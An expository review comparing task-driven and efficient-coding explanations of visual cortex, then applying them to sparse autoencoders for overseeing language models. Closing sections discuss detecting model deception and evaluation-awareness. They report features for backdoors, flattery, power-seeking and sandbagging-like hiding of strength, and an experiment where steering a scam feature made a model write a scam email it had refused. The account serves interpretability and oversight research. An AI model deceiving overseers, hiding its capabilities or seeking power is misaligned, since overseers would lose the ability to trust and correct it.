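The models differed in much more than supervision, which the paper's title suggests it tested. The unsupervised models were older designs such as HMAX and VisNet, and none was a modern deep network trained on a million images without labels. Some of the other unsupervised models had not learned from images at all. Labels alone did not help much. Two models trained on 884 labelled images scored 0.06 and 0.08 in human IT, below the best unsupervised model at 0.14. The deep network's advantage could have come from its depth or the amount of training data as well as from the labels.

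*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) avoids part of this problem by holding the architecture fixed. It compared networks trained on many different visual tasks with an untrained network of the same design. For most tasks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did, consistent with the order of the two areas in the brain. In the untrained network, and in those trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, both areas matched the same layer. Architecture alone therefore cannot explain the correspondence. The study concludes that V4 is specialised towards tasks that depend on the meaning of a scene.

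### Predicting V1

Efficient coding had its best results in V1, because the dictionary Olshausen and Field learned from natural images resembled V1's simple cells. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) asked whether features learned for recognition could do better there too. They recorded from V1 in two macaques while showing natural images and textures made from those images, and kept the 166 neurons that responded reliably. They predicted each neuron's firing from the features in one layer of VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories.

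| Model | Explainable variance predicted in V1 |
|---|---|
| VGG-19, fifth of 16 layers | 51.6% |
| Three-layer network that learned directly from the V1 recordings | 49.8% |
| Bank of striped filters (Gabor filters) | 45.6% |
| One linear filter for each neuron | 16.3% |

The first layer of VGG-19 predicted only 31%, so the best features were several processing steps away from the image. The network also needed far less neural data than the model trained on the recordings and did equally well with a fifth of the images. Cadena and colleagues see this as support for explaining even early visual cortex by high-level goals.

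The study is only limited evidence against sparse coding. Cadena and colleagues did not test sparse coding itself, because nobody had yet made it into a model that predicts V1's responses to natural images. The Gabor filters look like the entries of Olshausen and Field's dictionary, but the filter bank lacks the competition between overlapping entries that sparse coding adds. Cadena and colleagues list sparse coding among the candidates for the processing that the filter bank lacks.

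Other objectives have since done well on V1. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) describes a network that learns, without labels, to predict the immediate future of a film from its recent past. It predicted V1's responses to films of natural scenes at least as well as supervised recognition models and hierarchical sparse models did. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* (2026) adds feedback between layers. This version captured the response properties of visual cortical neurons better than the other theory-based models in the paper. These comparisons are partly unfair to recognition models, because films contain motion and a network does not need to represent motion to recognise objects in still photographs. But they do show that object recognition does not predict V1 better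 than every other objective.

The shape of V1's filters can also depend on the task. Turner and colleagues describe how Geisler and colleagues used natural images to derive the best filters for particular tasks. Filters for identifying the foreground were oriented either parallel or perpendicular to surface boundaries. Filters for identifying a patch of an image had less sharply divided orientations and looked more like V1's. An oriented filter could therefore come from a sparse code or from a task, and a theorist who starts from tasks still has to say which task.

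### Learning without labels

The most obvious objection to supervised networks as models of the brain is that no infant or monkey receives a million labelled photographs. In the lecture *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, Yamins (2025) calls such training an effective stand-in for whatever the brain does, but "just obviously deeply wrong". Yamins argues that researchers need an objective that an animal could realistically use and that still produces useful representations.

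Contrastive learning is the leading candidate. One version, instance recognition, works as follows.

1. The researchers alter an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the network converts the altered image into a short list of numbers, 128 of them in this version.
2. Training moves this list closer to the average of the lists that the network gave earlier versions of the same image.
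3. Training also moves it further from the lists for other images. Otherwise the network could satisfy the second step by giving every image the same list.

A difficulty is that the third step pushes apart two photographs of different dogs as strongly as a dog and a boat. A refinement called local aggregation addresses this. For each image it finds a broad set B of neighbours among the lists and a closer set C, and it minimises

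L = −log [P(C ∩ B) / P(B)]

where P of a set is the probability that the image belongs with that set, judging by the distances between the lists. The loss falls as the image moves towards its closest neighbours and away from the rest of B. Clusters that begin as slight similarities become tighter, and they often end up corresponding to categories that nobody labelled.

Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that networks trained in this way predicted responses in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as the best supervised networks. Training on noisy, limited recordings of what real children had seen was enough to produce brain-like representations. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, found that contrastive networks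 matched human fMRI data about as well as supervised ones, although neither kind captured some of the finer distinctions among inanimate objects.

These results remove the need for labels, even where labels had seemed most necessary. Some regions of human visual cortex respond mainly to faces and others mainly to places, which looks like specialisation for particular tasks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) found that units selective for such categories also appeared in a contrastive network trained without labels. That network predicted responses in the brain's face regions better than a model trained only on faces.

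The same line of work found that plain autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and rebuild it, did badly. The results therefore don't clearly support efficient coding, even though efficient coding also learns without labels. Yamins, a co-author of the study by Zhuang and colleagues, presents a comparison in which the autoencoder was "only good for V1". It predicted V4 and IT poorly, and its features were little use for judging an object's category, position or size. Networks that learned to fill in missing information, such as the colours of a grey photograph, did somewhat better in V4 and IT, and contrastive networks did better still.

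An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, so in a photo of a dog on grass, an error in the grass's texture is penalized as much as an equally large error in the dog's face. A contrastive network has to keep whatever distinguishes the image from others, but it can drop whatever changes when researchers crop or recolour it. The researchers choose these alterations, so they decide which differences the network can ignore. Turner and colleagues define goal-oriented approaches as those that explicitly treat some features of the stimulus differently from others. By that definition, contrastive learning is partly goal-oriented, although it uses no labels.

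In a careful comparison, *Models of primate ventral stream that categorize and visualize images*, Christensen and Zylberberg (2020) reached a different conclusion about autoencoders. They trained the same small network to classify items of clothing on natural backgrounds, to compress and rebuild the images, or to do both. They then measured the correlation between weighted sums of the network's units and weighted sums of the firing rates in macaque V4 and IT.

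| Training goal | Match to V4 | Match to IT |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and reconstruct | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Reconstruct | 0.239 | 0.262 |
| Classify | 0.21 | 0.240 |

Reconstruction beat classification in both areas, and combining the two did slightly better still. The design is cleaner than Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's because only the objective changed. However, the networks had only four layers, and training a network to sort clothing does little to encourage features that distinguish the other kinds of object the monkeys saw. The reported errors also came from repeatedly sampling units within the networks, so they do not measure how much the scores would change with retraining or with other monkeys. The study is a reasonable warning that reconstruction can outdo a narrow task. For large networks and varied photographs, Yamins's comparison is the better guide, and there reconstructing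 the image did not explain the later visual areas.

A poor result for autoencoders does not rule out efficient coding in general. Passi and colleagues' principal-components network also learned without a task, but it did not have to reconstruct the original pixels from its last layer, and it matched high-level cortex better than an untrained network did.

### What object classification leaves out

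Christensen and Zylberberg point out that, in earlier recordings, information about an object's position and size became easier to read out between V4 and IT. If the ventral stream existed only to classify objects, it could discard that information once it had used it. In Christensen and Zylberberg's networks, sensitivity to position increased with depth whenever reconstruction was part of the goal. In the network that only classified, it dropped at the final layer, and the units there were much more selective for category than the monkeys' neurons.

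In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) distinguish two ways a system can stop an object's pose from interfering with how it identifies the object. It can become invariant, discarding the pose, or it can factorise the two, representing pose and identity along separate directions of population activity so that a change in one does not disturb the readout of the other. Both would let a classifier succeed, so training for classification alone does not determine which the system will use. Lindsey and Issa found that cortex keeps information that classification does not require.

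This counts against classification as the sole objective but not against tasks in general, because an animal needs to know where a fruit is to pick it up. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because convolutional networks trained only to classify can also show position information that increases with depth, as Christensen and Zylberberg note. A network may keep information simply because nothing in its training removes it, so the presence of a variable does not show that the system's objective rewarded it.

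Engineering progress has raised a more direct problem for the 2014 results. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley and colleagues, 2023) found that as networks became still better classifiers, their fit to IT got worse. Yamins and colleagues had expected the fit to keep improving with recognition, which was a reasonable extrapolation for a time. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) extends the 2023 paper's conclusion beyond IT in its title.

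One explanation is that there are many ways to classify photographs accurately, and newer networks may have improved by using cues that primates do not use. Almost any improvement to an inaccurate network requires features that primates also have, such as tolerance to changes in position, but once a network is accurate, further gains may come from details specific to the training photographs. If so, the correlation that Yamins and colleagues found holds for the range of networks that existed in 2014 but is not a general law relating recognition to the brain.

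### Why a good fit does not identify the objective

All these studies argue from fit. A network learned to do A, the network resembles the brain, and so the brain was shaped by A. For this to work, networks that learned something else must resemble the brain less. In terms of probability, a good fit favours objective A over objective B by the ratio

P(good fit | A) / P(good fit | B)

In 2014, taking A as object recognition, researchers had a high value for the numerator of this fraction but almost no information about the denominator, because there were no good deep networks trained on other objectives. Once contrastive networks fitted the neural data equally well, the ratio between those two objectives fell to about one.

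A broader survey suggests that this will happen often. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Some dimensions appeared in nearly all the networks and others in only one. The shared dimensions best matched human fMRI. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If most of the similarity score comes from dimensions that nearly every network learns, we can infer little from the score about what any of them was trained to do.

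The objective still has some influence. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) accepts that networks converge on shared representations, but cites earlier work in which training data and objective often mattered more than architecture for similarity to brains and behaviour. The differences between networks are small compared with what they have in common.

The methods of comparison also hide differences. Suppose one network has a unit for feature *a* and another for feature *b*, while a second has units for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If a neuron responds only to *a*, linear regression predicts its response equally well from either network, because half the sum of the second network's units is *a*. More generally, any invertible linear mixing of a network's units leaves the best linear prediction unchanged, apart from the effects of limited data and of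 penalties on the weights. Regression can therefore show that a network contains the information in a neuron's response, but not that the network uses the same individual features as the brain.

The fitting procedure can matter as much as the network. Cadena and colleagues got their 51.6% for V1 using penalties that favoured sparse and smooth weights. Without penalties, the same features predicted only 33%, less than the Gabor filters did. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021), a study of nine networks from Kriegeskorte's laboratory, separates the effect of training on a task from the effect of reweighting the features to fit the brain. The networks all predicted well after both steps.

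Methods that compare whole arrangements of images avoid some of this flexibility but have a different weakness. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte give the example of a model with one feature that perfectly separates animate from inanimate things. If none of its other features reflects this division, the feature will hardly affect the distances between images, and the model will seem to lack the distinction. *Representation Biases* (2026) shows that the problem is systematic. Even when features are equally important to what a network computes, the network tends to represent some more strongly because they are simpler, more common in the data or earlier in a sequence. Variance-based comparisons with brains will therefore mostly compare the strongly represented features.

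Efficient coding faces the same difficulty, because signs of an efficient code can come from learning a task. People detect small changes from horizontal more easily than small changes from a diagonal, and horizontal edges are more common in the world. Efficient coding's standard prediction is that sensitivity will match frequency in this way. But Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found that the sensitivity of networks trained to recognise objects also matches the statistics of images. They proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, which reduces error in small steps, favours representations that are more sensitive to common features. The effect appears with both supervised and unsupervised objectives. It also occurs without a limit on the network's capacity, although such a limit is the usual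 reason for expecting an efficient code.

A very simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network has to learn the right weight wₖ* for each of several uncorrelated features, and that feature k has mean zero and variance sₖ². If the weights start at zero and training follows the gradient of half the average squared error, then after time t

wₖ(t) = wₖ*[1 − exp(−sₖ²t)]

By time 3, a feature with variance 1 has reached 95% of its proper weight, while a feature with variance 0.01 has reached only 3%, even if the task needs both equally. Both would eventually reach their proper weight, but a network or an animal that stops learning earlier will be more sensitive to the features that vary more. A rare feature's variance is roughly its frequency times the square of its size, so rare features are learned late for the same reason that a reconstruction objective gives them little weight.

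The task still matters in this example because it determines wₖ*, the proper weight for each feature. If the task does not need a feature, wₖ* is zero and training never increases the feature's weight, however common the feature is. An objective based on input statistics would represent that same common feature early. The two accounts therefore differ most over features that are common but useless or rare but important. An average score over thousands of natural images gives little weight to rare features, and most of the images in these experiments were not chosen to separate usefulness from frequency. The retina's direction-selective cells remain unusually informative because physiologists could vary the stimulus, see what the cells ignored and trace where their output went.

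## What carries over from brains to AI models

Neuroscientists disagree about which objective shaped the brain's representations, through evolution or learning. Language model researchers mostly know the shaping objective of their systems, because engineers chose it for training. They disagree about the reading objective, which an analyst optimises to describe the representations in the finished network.

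Knowing which objective shaped a brain area does not settle which objective is best for finding the features in it. Even if object recognition fully explained IT cortex, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs IT activity might still describe IT's contents well. Similarly, a researcher looking for cells in V1 that respond to motion would probably do better with labelled films than with a dictionary, even if efficient coding fully explained V1.

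Neuroscientists also have to choose an objective when they interpret neural activity. For example, some dopamine neurons respond to both the value of an event and its salience (how much it stands out). *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes DUNL, a kind of sparse autoencoder that separates these two responses in recordings of single neurons. The method can work whether or not evolution favoured sparseness in those cells.

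Other researchers start from labels. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* located food-selective regions by comparing brain responses to food with responses to other things, then checked the result on separate images. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* notes that three data-driven studies of responses to natural scenes found selectivity for food but reported none for tools, although the images included labelled scissors and utensils. The omission may only reflect which part of the cortex the studies examined, but it shows why an analyst can't treat a property's absence from a data-driven result as evidence that the brain doesn't represent it.

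### Reading a network that a task has shaped

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a three-step explanation of how reconstruction could work on a network that learned a task.

1. Hidden variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant, determine each image. The network then turns the image into an activation.
2. Under certain assumptions, a network that is as good as possible at classifying the images has activations that are a linear function of the hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues take this from a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024).
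3. If only a few hidden variables are active at a time, sparse coding can recover them from the activations, apart from their order and scale.

The third step works only if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times K log(N/K), where N is the number of possible variables and K is the maximum number active at once. For a million variables with 100 active, K log(N/K) is about 920, and activations in language models often have several thousand dimensions.

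Klindt and colleagues illustrate the second step with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. Adding the network's activations for the first two pictures gives roughly its activation for the third, whereas adding the pictures pixel by pixel gives only a blurry mixture.

The argument is not yet a proof for real networks. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, but a network in superposition has fewer. SAEs also fall short of the best possible recovery because their encoders are too simple. Finally, the theorem covers only variables that matter for the task. The network may discard other variables during training, and a sparse code cannot recover them once they are gone.

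An older result suggests that the objective used to find features matters even when it barely affects how well a model fits the brain. According to Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared two ways of analysing word statistics, one sparse and one close to PCA. Both predicted human behaviour and fMRI signals about equally well. But when people had to pick the word that did not belong in a group, their precision was 92% with the sparse features and 46% with the PCA-like ones.

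### Neurons as factors and neurons as data

Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a modern form of sparse coding that takes neuron activations as the signal to be encoded. The equations have barely changed since 1996, when the neurons' activity was instead the sparse code itself.

| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data to reconstruct | Pixels | Activations of a network's neurons |
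| Dictionary entries | Small images | Directions in activation space |
| Sparse weights | Predicted activity of V1 neurons | Strengths of features |
| Independent comparison | Recordings from V1 | No recordings of the features |

Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the sparse factors that explain an image, whereas an SAE takes neuron activations as its data and learns features that explain them. Sparse coding predicts that each simple cell in V1 has a describable function, but researchers train SAEs because single neurons in language models usually don't. The match between the 1996 dictionary and V1 is therefore not evidence that an SAE finds a language model's features. Olshausen and Field's test on artificial images is a better precedent, because the method recovered sparse components that the researchers had put there.

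Nobody has a list of the true components of a real language model. Olshausen and Field could compare their dictionary with recorded cells, but there are no separate recordings to compare with an SAE's features. Ba raises the same problem for DUNL and SAEs, noting that a person has to label the extracted components and that it remains open whether they are the real ones.

The reversal also weakens an argument against reconstruction. In Yamins's comparison, autoencoders trained on images poorly predicted responses in the later visual areas. But those autoencoders had to reproduce pixels, whereas an SAE reproduces the activations of a network that has already learned a task. That network may have dropped much of the input and amplified what it uses. Templeton and colleagues scaled all the activations by a single number before training their SAEs, which left the relative sizes of the model's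 features unchanged. An SAE can therefore inherit some task relevance from the model. How much is uncertain, because a feature's size does not always reflect its importance.

### Does a sparse code reveal the model or the world?

Olshausen and Field wanted their dictionary to capture structure in natural scenes, whereas an analyst of a language model wants to capture structure in the model itself. Critics object that a sparse code may instead capture structure in the world that the model's text describes.

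A network that estimates house prices might have a layer whose activations contain just two variables, size and age, along perpendicular directions, with later layers using only those two numbers. If a typical farmhouse has size 3 and age 4 on the network's scales, a dictionary with one entry for size and one for age can reconstruct it exactly with weights 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 7λ. A single entry in the farmhouse's direction can do it with a weight of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If the dictionary has room, adding a farmhouse entry therefore lowers the loss, although the later layers never use "farmhouse" as a variable.

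Good summary variables can often occur in any combination. Every house has both a size and an age, so a sparsity penalty discourages the dictionary from representing the two variables that explain the price. An analyst who looked only at the dictionary would misunderstand how the network calculates the price, even though the list of house types would be accurate.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a model of text has to represent the world the text describes. A mention of a farmhouse changes which words are likely to come next, so training rewards a language model for representing farmhouses. Text also covers so many subjects that most variables are irrelevant most of the time. The size and age of houses don't matter in a soup recipe or a line of code, so even these two variables are sparse across a corpus. A dictionary also has a limited number of entries, and representing each variable separately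 uses far fewer of them than representing every combination.

The reply makes it likely that many dictionary entries correspond to something the model represents, but it does not show that the model computes with those entries as units. A dictionary with millions of entries also has room for common combinations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained SAEs can learn different individual features while covering the same subspaces. In the house example, this would happen if every dictionary covered the plane of size and age but divided it differently. Comparing trained networks with random ones can help separate what the model learned from structure already in the text.

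How much the objection matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. An entry that tracks the content of the text is good enough for finding conversations that mention explosives, but an overseer who wants to know how the model decides whether to refuse needs the variables that later layers use.

### Known objectives and editable activations

Engineers know a language model's training objective exactly. Usually, the model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and further training then rewards preferred answers. But as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", so knowing the objective doesn't give engineers a list of the features that result.

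Researchers can also do experiments on a model that would be impossible on a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that they can record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, read the strength of every connection, and change any neuron. Different laboratories can also study exactly the same network. In one example, researchers removed features from a game-playing network and made it blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Neuroscientists often infer what a representation does from how well an artificial network fits it, but researchers studying a language model can change the representation and measure the effect.

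Such experiments still need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so it exaggerates the region's role. In language models, removing a component can make its role look too small, because later components partly compensate. Similarly, when experimenters briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one hemisphere of mice, its activity pattern quickly recovered with help from the other hemisphere, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover during the delay before the movement. A feature with a spare copy elsewhere could therefore seem irrelevant to a model's output if a researcher deleted only one copy.

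Brains and models both contain information that they do not use for the behaviour under study. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require. A neuroscientist explaining a behaviour can ignore this information, but an overseer may not be able to, because the overseer's question may be about something outside the model's task.

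Deception shows the difference, because a model that predicts novels and news reports benefits from representing anyone's lies, whereas an overseer wants to know whether the model itself is lying now. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet that changed its output when manipulated, but they warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Simply adding features together makes the problem worse. Klindt and colleagues note that the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" does not show which shape is blue. Similarly, the sum of "user", "assistant" and "deceives" would not show who is deceiving whom unless the model also represented the roles.

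### Codes for one use and for many

Turner and colleagues reconcile the two accounts of the brain by proposing that a general code suits a front end shared by many behaviours, while a specialised code suits a pathway that serves only one.

A short calculation shows why this number could matter for reading a model too. Suppose that each later stage needs one number, w·x, which it computes from the activation x with its own weights w. If a reconstruction differs from x by an error e, the stage's number is wrong by w·e. Let every w have length one. If the stages are so varied that their weights point evenly in all d directions, then

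average of (w·e)² = ||e||²/d

The right-hand side is the squared reconstruction error divided by a constant. For a front end with many varied uses, minimising reconstruction error therefore also minimises the average error in those uses. If there is only one use, only the error along its w matters, and a dictionary's accuracy in reconstructing everything else does not help.

An overseer who asks questions about an activation is also using it. In discovery, the overseer doesn't yet know which questions to ask, which favours reconstruction. In detection, the question is known, so a probe can estimate w directly. But a reconstruction with a low average error can still fail completely on one question, for example if all the error lies along the direction for "this is a test".

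By the same reasoning, reconstruction should do best in the early and middle layers, and training for effects on output should become more competitive towards the last layer. In a typical transformer, the design behind most language models, many later computations use a middle layer's activation, both at its own token and, through attention, at later tokens. The last layer's activation is used only to predict the next token. Current practice loosely fits this prediction. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected abstract features there. Barez and colleagues describe middle layers as having the richest features and late layers as increasingly task-specific, but they present this as a rule of thumb, so it is weak support.

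The prediction is an inference from the eye to transformers and may be wrong. Depth is only a rough proxy for the number of uses, since the retina's direction-selective cells are specialised even though they come early in the visual pathway. A transformer could have both general and specialised directions within one layer. Turner and colleagues mention networks trained on both speech and music that split into separate pathways. They call their proposal an intuition and ask whether any general rule determines when each account applies.

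Researchers could test the prediction by training two dictionaries of equal size and sparsity at each of several layers, one to reconstruct the activations and one to preserve the model's output. They would then measure how well the best single entry in each dictionary detects a fixed list of labelled properties, including some that do not affect the output. If the reasoning holds, reconstruction's advantage should shrink in later layers and be largest for the properties that do not affect the output. An advantage of the same size at every layer would be evidence against using depth as a guide. Researchers could then use the model's weights to estimate how many later components read from each direction, and check whether that number predicts the advantage better than depth does.

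## The case for learning features by reconstruction

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so overseers cannot use one to look for a dangerous tendency that nobody has thought of. Behavioural tests have the same limitation, because people write them for the failures they can imagine. To find such a tendency before it causes harm, overseers need a method that searches a model's activations without labels.

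This argument shows the need for a method without labels, but not for reconstruction specifically. Training a dictionary to preserve the model's output also needs no labels. Reconstruction's advantage is that it also rewards capturing features the model represents but doesn't act on. How much this advantage matters depends on whether dictionaries recover the model's real features, and whether those include the dangerous ones.

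### Searching without labels

Starting from named concepts can mislead researchers even when they study the right part of a model. Templeton and colleagues give the example of Othello-GPT, a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features that meant "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but the model represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Researchers who learn a dictionary of features do not have to assume either scheme in advance.

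*Position* illustrates discovery with a study by Movva and colleagues, who wanted to know which concepts predict how much engagement a news headline gets.

1. They trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.
2. They selected the dictionary entries that best predicted engagement.
3. A language model described what the headlines that activated each selected entry had in common.
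4. Each description became a hypothesis, which researchers can test by labelling headlines for the concept directly.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. The last step explains why an imperfect dictionary can still be good for discovery. An entry that misses half the headlines about protests would be a bad detector, but researchers can still learn from it that protests matter, and then stop using it.

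*Position* also describes a use closer to oversight. Movva and colleagues applied the same approach to data that companies use to train models, in which people choose between two model responses. They found that people often chose toxic responses, the kind of problem a company might not think to check for.

However, "unknown" in these studies means only that researchers could not say in advance which concept would answer their question, though they might know the concept well. They also had an outcome to predict, such as engagement or a person's choice, and used it to pick a few entries out of thousands. An overseer worried about a danger that has not yet appeared has no such outcome and would have to find the relevant entry another way.

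### When a sparse code has only one solution

A dictionary is most useful for discovery if its entries match the features that the model has. Under certain conditions, the activations alone determine those features. Suppose that an activation x equals Az, where the columns of A are the true feature directions and z lists their strengths, of which at most K are non-zero. If a different code z′ with at most K non-zero entries gave the same activation, then

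A(z − z′) = 0

and z − z′ would have at most 2K non-zero entries. So if no set of 2K or fewer feature directions can cancel out like this, z and z′ must be the same.

For example, three features in a plane could point right, up, and along the diagonal between them. If only one can be present at a time, every activation has a single explanation. If two can be present, an activation along the diagonal could come from the diagonal feature alone or from the other two together.

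An SAE has to learn A as well as z, which is harder. The features must occur in enough different combinations, since no method could separate two features that always appear together. Klindt and colleagues cite proofs that the solution can be unique in this case too, but they also note that finding the best sparse code is computationally hard, so a real algorithm may find a worse one.

These results assume that activations are sums of feature directions, but the theorem behind Klindt and colleagues' argument establishes this only for networks without superposition. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) relaxes that condition. It considers a classification task in which the correct label depends on many sparse variables only through a smaller number of weighted sums. If the network has at least as many dimensions as there are sums, the part of the best network's representation that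 is used for classification is linear in the variables. Sparse coding can then recover all the variables, provided that the weighted sums satisfy the cancellation condition. With fewer dimensions, that part of the representation is generally nonlinear, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In their simulations, sparse coding without labels reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and the correlation fell as more became active. A supervised version recovered the variables almost perfectly, which suggests that the information was present and the difficult part was learning the dictionary.

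Under the theory, the part of the representation that the classifier does not use could take any form. The theory also describes the last layer before the output, whereas researchers often train dictionaries on middle layers. Identifiability is therefore a reason to expect that sparse coding can work, but it does not guarantee that sparse coding will find a feature an overseer cares about, such as "this is a test", in a model that does not act on it.

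### The recovery principle

Language models probably represent far more features than any dictionary has entries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask what a dictionary learns when it is too small to include them all. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that a dictionary of the right sparsity learns the most prevalent features, while a larger one also learns less prevalent features. They call this the recovery principle.

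More exactly, let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is present, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. For a dictionary with m entries, let T(m) be the sum of pⱼ over all features after the first m. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of features. In other words, a feature has to be common compared with all the features beyond the first m put together.

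Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and has room for only a few words. A single word for the pair would save space, but the person would then need another word for "without the pavement" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are just as economical and cover more situations. The same need for economy favours dictionary entries for single features over entries for combinations.

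Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls in proportion to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m. Ignoring the constant, that is about 23 features for a dictionary with 512 entries and about 362 for one with 131,072. If frequencies fall only as 1/i, a pattern common in language known as Zipf's law, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary has nearly as many entries as there are features. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the features, so the principle may describe practice better than the bound does.

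The theorem also assumes that small groups of dictionary directions never come close to cancelling out. This excludes the "farmhouse" entry from the earlier house-price example, because its direction is a weighted sum of the directions for size and age. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this assumption, so the theorem does not show that a real dictionary will avoid such entries.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on 90 million texts, and counted two entries as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

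If small dictionaries learn real features, larger ones should contain them too. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of entries for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share features that are common in both collections. Between 26% and 59% of their entries matched, compared with at most 15% of the directions from principal components analysis, which suggests that similarity between the collections does not fully explain the matches.

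The recovery principle implies a third prediction, that a broad feature lost to feature splitting should eventually come back alongside the narrow ones. In feature splitting, narrower entries in a larger dictionary replace a broad entry from a small one. Critics often cite this as a sign that the entries are arbitrary. The table shows how often the entry for words beginning with "a" was active on four groups of such words.

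| Dictionary entries | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the 2,048-entry dictionary, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of their words, and each entry's direction included some of the general "a" direction. The general entry returned in the largest dictionary. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries per text as the largest ones, so too tight a limit on active entries may be the main cause of splitting.

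Allowing a dictionary to use too many entries at a time also harms feature recovery. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an eight-dimensional toy network that represented 22 features well. A top-k dictionary found all 22 when it used about four entries at a time. With 13 entries it found only 11% of them, although its reconstruction error was less than a fifth of the error with six entries. Researchers therefore cannot find the right sparsity just by choosing the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error.

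These tests are good evidence that dictionary entries are more stable than critics have suggested. They are weaker evidence that the entries are the model's own units, because an entry for a common combination could also persist across sizes and collections of text. Embedding models also do a different job from models that write text, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

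### Frequency and importance

Like the SAE loss, the recovery principle favours common features, whether or not they matter to an overseer. A feature for commas is common but useless for oversight, while a feature for deceiving an evaluator may appear in one text in a million.

In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, whether a concept had an entry depended strongly on how often it occurred in text. The model could name every London borough and many streets within them, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team compared how often each name occurred in text with whether the dictionary had an entry for it. A concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, which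 had about 12 million live entries, that frequency was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries to have the same chance.

This coverage is much better than the recovery theorem guarantees. But the team chose concepts that a single word can name, and the rule may not hold for something like suspicion of being tested, which has no fixed wording. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, although someone looking for an unknown concept might not think to combine them.

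Overseers can partly control how often a feature appears, because they choose the text on which the dictionary trains. Templeton and colleagues' training text included no conversations formatted as chats with an assistant. Adding many of these, or records of models working as agents, should make features for an assistant's behaviour more common. This requires guessing where a danger might appear, but the guess is much less specific than a label.

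### Safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues gave the first major demonstration that dictionaries of a production model contain features an overseer might care about. They found features for security holes and backdoors in code, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, seeking power, and hiding one's strength while waiting for the right moment. Forcing a feature to a high value often changed the model's behaviour to match. For example, the model wrote a scam email it otherwise refused to write when the scam feature was set to ten times its normal maximum.

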